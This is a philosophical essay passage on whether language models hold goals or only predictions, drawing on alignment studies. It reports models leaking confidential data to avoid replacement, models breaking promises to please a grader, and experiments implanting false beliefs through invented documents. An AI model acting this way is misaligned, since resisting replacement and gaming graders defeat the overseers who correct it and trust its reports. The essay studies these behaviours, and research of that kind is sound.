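An error that nothing corrects may still do little harm. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues along these lines in a 2025 essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He accepts that if a system had enormous power and pursued some long-term outcome as hard as it could, a slight mistake in that outcome might ruin everything. But he thinks developers should instead build a system that follows instructions and rejects certain options, such as resisting shutdown.

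For that purpose, he suggests, a system's motives could differ somewhat from human ones. He imagines a system that is meant to care about honesty but instead cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training and differs from it in some unusual cases. The system is unsafe only if it meets such cases and the difference leads it to do something dangerous. Two honest people probably also disagree about a few strange cases, and we can still trust both of them.

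Carlsmith compares this with classifying pictures. Tricks that would not fool a person can fool a program that recognizes cats, which suggests that it does not recognize them as we do, but it still classifies most new pictures correctly. He adds that sorting pictures requires a less exact concept of a cat than producing the most catlike image possible, because a search for that image will find any flaw in the concept. Similarly, a system that only has to reject dishonest actions can work with a less exact concept of honesty than one that tries to make the world as honest as possible.

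The comparison helps most with judging whether an action breaks an instruction. This is like forming a belief, because the question has a right answer and further evidence can improve a system's ability to find it. Carlsmith explicitly claims more. He expects that a system which chooses to follow instructions in training will usually also choose to follow them in new situations, provided it wasn't merely putting on a show for its trainers. His evidence is that the good behaviour of existing models has extended fairly well to situations outside their training. This gives his view some support, although OpenAI found that the effect of its alignment training faded with distance from the training situations. Carlsmith himself considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to keep systems smarter than people from seeking power.

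Beren Millidge had made a bolder case in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), whose title reverses Yudkowsky's conclusion. He argued that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the part that scores answers is often a small addition to a much larger model. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. Models also learn about human values from ordinary text, since people often write about them.

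These are good reasons to expect a capable model to have accurate beliefs about what people value, but weaker reasons to expect it to act on those beliefs. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, for example, the invented documents stated both the leadership's preferences and the grader's, and late in training the model tended to follow the grader. Millidge concedes that he does not fully understand how to instil values in a system that learns some of its behaviour directly from reward. He also warns that a system trained hard against a much smaller judge may find answers that the judge scores highly for the wrong reasons.

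## Language models whose predictions work like goals

A language model may know what people value without acting on it, but it acts directly on what it learns from text about how an AI assistant would write. When it answers as an assistant, it predicts how such an assistant would continue the conversation, and the predicted continuation becomes its answer. The same state seems both to describe the assistant's behaviour and to produce it.

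### From predicting text to writing it

As a language model learns to predict text, it gives a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) gives the example of a text that begins "New Orleans is in". A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. Training changes the model to match the text, never the text to match the model, so at this stage its predictions have only the mind-to-world direction of fit. Engineers call a model with no other training a *base model*. Given part of a sermon or a quarrel, it tends to continue in the same manner.

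To make the model write, a program picks a token to which the model gives a fairly high probability, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in, so the text depends on the model's predictions. Suppose the model predicts that an assistant would decline a certain request 90 per cent of the time, and the program picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. About 90 of every 100 conversations will then contain a refusal. If the prediction had been 10 per cent, about 10 would. Either way, the conversations would match the prediction, so they could not show that it was wrong.

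Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a conversation with a chatbot as a dialogue in which the user writes one part and the language model completes the part of a character, the Assistant. To do so, the model has to simulate how that character would respond. The paper proposes that models learn to simulate many characters while learning to predict text, and that later training, called *post-training*, brings out one of them and refines it. Post-training makes helpful and knowledgeable responses more probable and harmful ones less so.

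Post-training also changes what could make a prediction wrong. If raters reward refusals, the model's probability of refusing rises even if the assistants in its original training texts hardly ever refused. That probability is then no longer a good forecast of what assistants in general do, and is accurate only about what this model will write, which it determines. An unwanted refusal is still a mistake by the developers' standard, but it is like a shopper buying the wrong item, not a detective recording the wrong one.

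When the woman with a train to catch overslept, her forecast no longer matched her goal, because her plan was going wrong. A developer could test a language model in a similar way by writing the opening of the Assistant's reply himself, so that the Assistant seems to have begun granting a request it would normally decline. A system that was only forecasting would probably continue granting the request, because replies that begin by agreeing usually continue that way. A system with something like a goal of declining would stop and decline, even though the text so far made that improbable.

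### Wanting to refuse and expecting a refusal

Suppose a chat model never recommends shares to buy. We could say that it wants to avoid recommending shares, or that it firmly expects the Assistant never to recommend any. Both descriptions lead us to predict a refusal, so they can seem equivalent.

Predictions and goals differ at least in whom they are about. A novelist may expect her villain to lie in the next chapter without wanting to lie herself. But her own wants show in the other things she does, such as paying her taxes and talking to her friends. A model that only ever writes as the Assistant does nothing else that could show wants different from the Assistant's.

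Evidence about how other assistants behave is a better way to tell the two descriptions apart. If the model refuses to recommend shares because of an expectation about assistants, learning that most assistants do recommend them should weaken the refusal. If it refuses because of a desire, learning this should make no difference, just as rain in London doesn't change whether Sam wants sunshine. So the two descriptions are equivalent only if such evidence would have the same effect under both.

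The test can mislead, because a change in behaviour can have other explanations. A new employee who wears a tie to fit in with his colleagues will stop when he learns that they have stopped. His desire to wear a tie was derived from a basic desire to fit in, which has not changed. Similarly, a model might have a general tendency to do whatever assistants do.

How the evidence reaches the model also matters. If an experimenter puts it in the prompt, the model may not accept it. If she puts it in the training data, gradient descent may change a goal directly, as it did in the heater controller. The most informative training documents therefore state a fact without giving an example of the behaviour she will measure.

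### Training on documents about AI systems

Many texts on the internet describe AI systems that deceive people or seize power. If a model learns from these texts what an AI assistant is like, it may behave the same way. Researchers call this possibility *self-fulfilling misalignment*. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-weight model from scratch.

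One version learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most of the discussion of AI, about 9 per cent of the data. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the data. These documents, such as news stories, lectures and film plots, showed an AI facing a difficult choice. The AI behaved badly in one set and well in the other.

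The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The invented documents covered only some of the situations, so the researchers could use the rest to test whether the effect carried over.

| Version of the model | Bad choices, situations the documents covered | Bad choices, other situations |
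|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 per cent | 6 per cent |

These results are what one would expect if the models' choices were predictions about AI assistants. A base model does the same task whether it is asked to choose or asked how an AI would choose, and Tice and colleagues designed their questions to measure what the model predicts an assistant will do. The results are therefore good evidence that descriptions of AI affect these predictions. They are weaker evidence about goals, because picking one of two printed options is very different from pursuing a goal.

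The effect also lasted through standard post-training. When the researchers then told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given ordinary text still chose badly 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model given documents about well-behaved AI. The model given documents about badly behaved AI ended up choosing better than the one given ordinary text, which is hard to explain if models simply come to behave like the AI described in their training documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away in a model that was trained on more descriptions of it.

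OpenAI's study of alignment training used some of the same documents and found the same puzzle. In most of the more realistic conversations, models trained on documents about good AI and about bad AI behaved about equally well, and on one test of concern for human well-being the model trained on bad AI did better. Both did at least as well in conversation as a model trained on neither set. The researchers suggest that either set may simply make the subject more prominent to the model. If the model just behaved as it predicted AIs would behave, the two sets should have had opposite effects.

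Documents may affect a model more when they explain a behaviour that the model also sees in examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a small model different documents about an assistant's values. One set explained the assistant's taste in cheese by a preference for affordable things, and the other by a preference for American things. Both copies then learned from the same conversations, in which the assistant said, for example, that it preferred cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards the first copy also favoured cheaper art, transport and clothes, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

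Li and colleagues also tested the method on a more serious problem. They put models in charge of a company's email, where the models learned that the company might replace them and had a chance to prevent it by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. Before this training, two models did harm in 68 and 54 per cent of cases. The rates fell to 5 and 7 per cent after the models trained on documents explaining why an assistant should accept being replaced, and then on examples of good conversations. Training without the documents, on examples that spelled out the assistant's reasoning, reduced the rates to 48 and 14 per cent. The example conversations were simple exchanges with a single reply, so the models seem to have learned from the documents how to extend them to a harder case. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) likewise used documents about a model's intended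 character to improve its conduct in situations it had not trained on, and the improvement survived further reinforcement learning.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether wanting and expecting are the same. The researchers trained models to do an invented job, assigning trading ships' crews to voyages. They first trained some models on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow a charter, which gives each voyage to the qualified crew that has had the fewest that year and never mentions cost. They trained others on text about dispatchers who maximize profit. All the models then learned from 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the models trained on the charter text followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and those trained on the profit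 text chose profit 92 per cent of the time.

Then the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with cases that favoured the opposite motive. The charter readers now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the profit readers chose profit 46 per cent of the time.

A good forecaster would do the same, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the documents had barely changed the models. The other 98 per cent of the examples are no evidence of the dispatcher's motive, because both motives lead to the same choice. Suppose someone starts out 99 per cent sure that the dispatcher follows the charter, and thinks a profitable breach is ten times as likely from a profit-seeker as from a charter-follower who has slipped. After one breach, the odds that the dispatcher follows the charter fall to about 10 to 1, and after a second they are about even. After 164, hardly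 any doubt remains that the dispatcher seeks profit. A motive that so little evidence can overturn behaves more like a belief about the dispatcher than like a goal.

One result doesn't fit this explanation. In conversation, the models that had switched to profit described and endorsed the charter about as often as those that had not, and they still claimed to prefer following rules to making money. When reinforcement learning replaced the examples, some models quoted the charter while reasoning about a case and then chose the profitable crew. They resemble Sally, who kept smoking although she knew she had very good reasons to stop. The comparison is imperfect because a model can learn to recite a document as easily as it learns anything else, so its praise for the charter may not express a belief.

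The claim that wanting and expecting are the same can mean two things. In the first sense, a model always expects what it does, because its output comes from its own probabilities. The claim is then true of every language model, however it behaves, so it gives no information about this one. In the second sense, an expectation about the Assistant is a belief that the model also uses to answer questions about the Assistant. The claim is then false of the dispatchers, who described themselves as following the charter but did not follow it.

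### Changing a belief and leaving the goal alone

The documents in these experiments describe what an AI does, so they can change a belief about the Assistant and the Assistant's behavior at once. Højmark and colleagues avoided this by giving their two copies of a model documents that described only what the grader and OpenAI's leadership preferred.

Late in its reinforcement learning, the model broke its promise to a supervisor 87 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finished work, and 9 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Earlier in the same run, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78.

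The two late copies did opposite things because they had opposite beliefs, so whatever connected those beliefs to their conduct must have been much the same in both. A Humean would say the same of two people who both want to please their employer but disagree about what the employer likes. The connecting state did not change with the facts about the grader, and it made the model do whatever the grader favored. One could still call it an expectation, formed when the model read that AI systems do what their graders reward. But the gap between the copies grew during reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for its conduct and did not add texts about AI. That suggests the training strengthened a pull toward pleasing the grader, which is closer to a goal.

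All of this assumes that documents can give a model real beliefs. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of the usual 350. They had other models write 40,000 documents that took the baking claim for granted, mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and trained a model with 70 billion weights on the mixture. They then checked whether the model used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment.

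The model usually acted on the false fact. It also stuck to the fact when the researchers said they had just trained it on something false and told it to rely on common sense, and it generally did so through a debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. The result depended on how absurd the fact was. A model that had learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square used the wrong law to solve physics problems, but it could identify that law as an error when asked what was wrong with a passage that stated it.

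Stating the fact in a model's prompt worked less well. The model would use the fact in related tasks but often dropped it when challenged, which is why Højmark and colleagues used documents. A model that read in its prompt that OpenAI's leadership insisted on some trivial coding style would probably not believe it, and might guess that somebody was testing it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried a compromise, training a model on documents so that it would accept the facts listed in a special part of its prompt. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from ordinary prompting, but the model still abandoned them under repeated objections more easily than beliefs from training on thousands of documents about a single fact.

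For a model whose weights are frozen, a state's persistence in conversation is poor evidence that the state is a goal. The belief about cakes persists through good arguments, as Fred's belief in dry weather did, but nothing suggests that the model tries to get people to bake at 450 degrees. A belief that developers have trained into the weights can survive a conversation simply because the conversation does not change the weights.

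### Looking for beliefs inside a network

Because behaviour leaves so much undetermined, researchers have also looked inside the models. A person's brain is hard to observe in detail, but anyone who runs a language model can read all its weights and all its *activations*, the temporary numbers it computes while processing a text. A *probe* is a small separate program that estimates something, such as whether the model treats a sentence as true, using only the activations and not the sentence itself.

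Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief. They treat all four as matters of degree.

*Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right about questions we would expect the model to get right, because true beliefs should help explain why the model does so well. This excludes questions such as whether humans have free will.

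*Coherence* requires that a model treat equivalent sentences alike and respect logic. If the model represents "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also represent "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true and the denial of the first sentence as false.

*Uniformity* requires that the same method of reading the representation work for every subject, including the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.

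*Use* requires that the model's output depend on the representation. An experimenter can check this by changing the activations. If she reverses the part that seems to mark "75 is bigger than 50" as true, the model should start making mistakes about which number is larger.

A representation can meet one condition for belief without being a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann (2025), in *Still no lie detector for language models*, examined a probe that other researchers had trained on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". It sorted true from false with more than 80 per cent accuracy on a set of common facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negative sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, close to chance. Training the probe on some other negative sentences did not solve the problem.

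The probe may have detected something that correlates with truth in simple sentences, perhaps that "Paris" and "capital of France" are associated. Many properties match truth on any list of settled facts, including being easy to verify online and being what most Westerners believe. A method that relied on coherence alone also failed when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it. Most Westerners' beliefs are also fairly coherent, so coherence can't distinguish them from the model's beliefs.

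Slocum and colleagues found a similar disagreement between probes and behaviour. Their probes, trained on ordinary true and false statements, classified most of the implanted facts as true, including those the model had only read in its prompt. But the model often gave up the facts from its prompt under pressure. A stricter probe, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, picked out all but the most plausible falsehoods, such as an invented recent event. Slocum and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the model disbelieved the falsehoods, because the invented documents also had a distinctive style, with more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages.

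The evidence so far shows that a probe which succeeds on one kind of sentence may be tracking something other than belief. It doesn't show that we can't reliably match a network's features with beliefs at all. Checking all four conditions would catch many of these errors. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may turn out to have nothing that meets the conditions, and think it would then be much less useful to credit the models with beliefs.

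### Finding a goal by changing it

The four conditions are for belief, and a goal would have to meet different ones. Accuracy can't be one of them. A dispatcher's goal of giving each voyage to the crew that has had the fewest is no more of a goal if dispatchers actually do this, just as the shopper's list is no better for matching what is already in his basket. Use would still be a condition, but an experimenter should see a different effect from changing a goal than from changing a belief.

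If someone secretly changes the shopper's belief about where the butter is, he goes to the wrong shelf and comes home without it, so he does badly by his own standard. If they instead change "butter" to "jam" on his list, he goes to the jam shelf and comes home with jam, having done a different job well. Changing a system's record of the world should make it worse at what it is doing, while changing its goal should make it good at something else.

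Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the difference between beliefs and desires matters for their condition of use. A model trying to tell the truth and one trying to deceive will both do better with true beliefs, but they will write very different things. To predict the effect of changing a belief, we therefore have to know what the model is trying to do, and nobody yet understands large models well enough to tell.

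The prediction that the Assistant will not recommend shares is a difficult case. It is accurate, since the Assistant doesn't recommend any. It could easily be coherent and uniform, and the model relies on it in deciding what to write. But if an experimenter reversed it, the model would probably recommend shares, perhaps quite competently, rather than start making mistakes. In that respect the state behaves like a goal. The experimenter could also check whether the change had altered the model's answers to questions about what assistants do. If it had, the same state would be serving as both record and goal. The answers would probably often stay the same, since training that changed how the dispatchers assigned crews hardly changed how they talked about the charter.

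Preferences also have strengths, and Baines and colleagues measured one by raising the price of the crew that the charter favoured. Models that had read about the charter and seen only the ambiguous examples kept choosing that crew at about the same rate, however much more it cost. After training with the 2 per cent of contrary examples, they chose it less often as the extra cost rose. This training had replaced a fixed rule with something more like a trade-off. The measurement doesn't show where in the network the trade-off is. As with Ana and the weather, choices alone may fit more than one account of an agent's beliefs and desires, and evidence from inside the network could help to decide between them.

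### Whether a model, an agent or a character has the desire

Philosophers who think that language models have something like a mind usually make a stronger case for beliefs than for desires. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), conclude that language models have robust internal representations of the world. One of their examples is a model that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves, such as F5 and D6. A probe could classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

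This record has to change with every move, as the detective's does with every purchase. The model's tendency to suggest legal moves stays the same throughout the game, but this does not show that the model represents legal play as a goal.

Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have desires. They think the answer depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals, and they find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive. They also mention that language models may be so unlike existing minds that there is no fact about whether our concepts apply to them. The experiments with documents support their caution. If 164 examples can reverse a model's motive, it may be too early to say what the model wants, although human desires can also change quickly.

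Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, find it easier to attribute desires to *language agents*, which combine a language model with a memory and a planning procedure. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants are language agents. A program records each agent's observations in a file of ordinary sentences, which the model uses to plan the agent's day. One agent's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked them what they would like to do, and worked their suggestions into its plans.

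Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that most theories imply that such agents have beliefs and desires. Many of these theories, such as the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's, treat a desire as a disposition to act, and the agent with the party seems to have such a disposition. It may not have desires according to theories that require feelings, such as the view that to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure when it seems to be the case.

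In a sense, these agents store beliefs and desires separately, as the heating system needed to. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent believes something if its file contains a sentence saying so, and desires it if the file contains the same sentence after the words "You desire that". If nobody came to the party, the program would add that observation to the file, but the sentence about the goal would stay.

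For the language model that reads the file, though, both sentences are descriptions. One describes the town and the other describes someone who lives there, and the model predicts what a person like that would do next. This prediction gets the party organized because the program carries out whatever the model writes. If someone deleted the sentence about the desire, the model would not keep working toward a party. The agent as a whole may therefore want the party on Stalnaker's definition even though the model inside it has no preference about parties, just as a novelist can make a character long for something she does not want herself.
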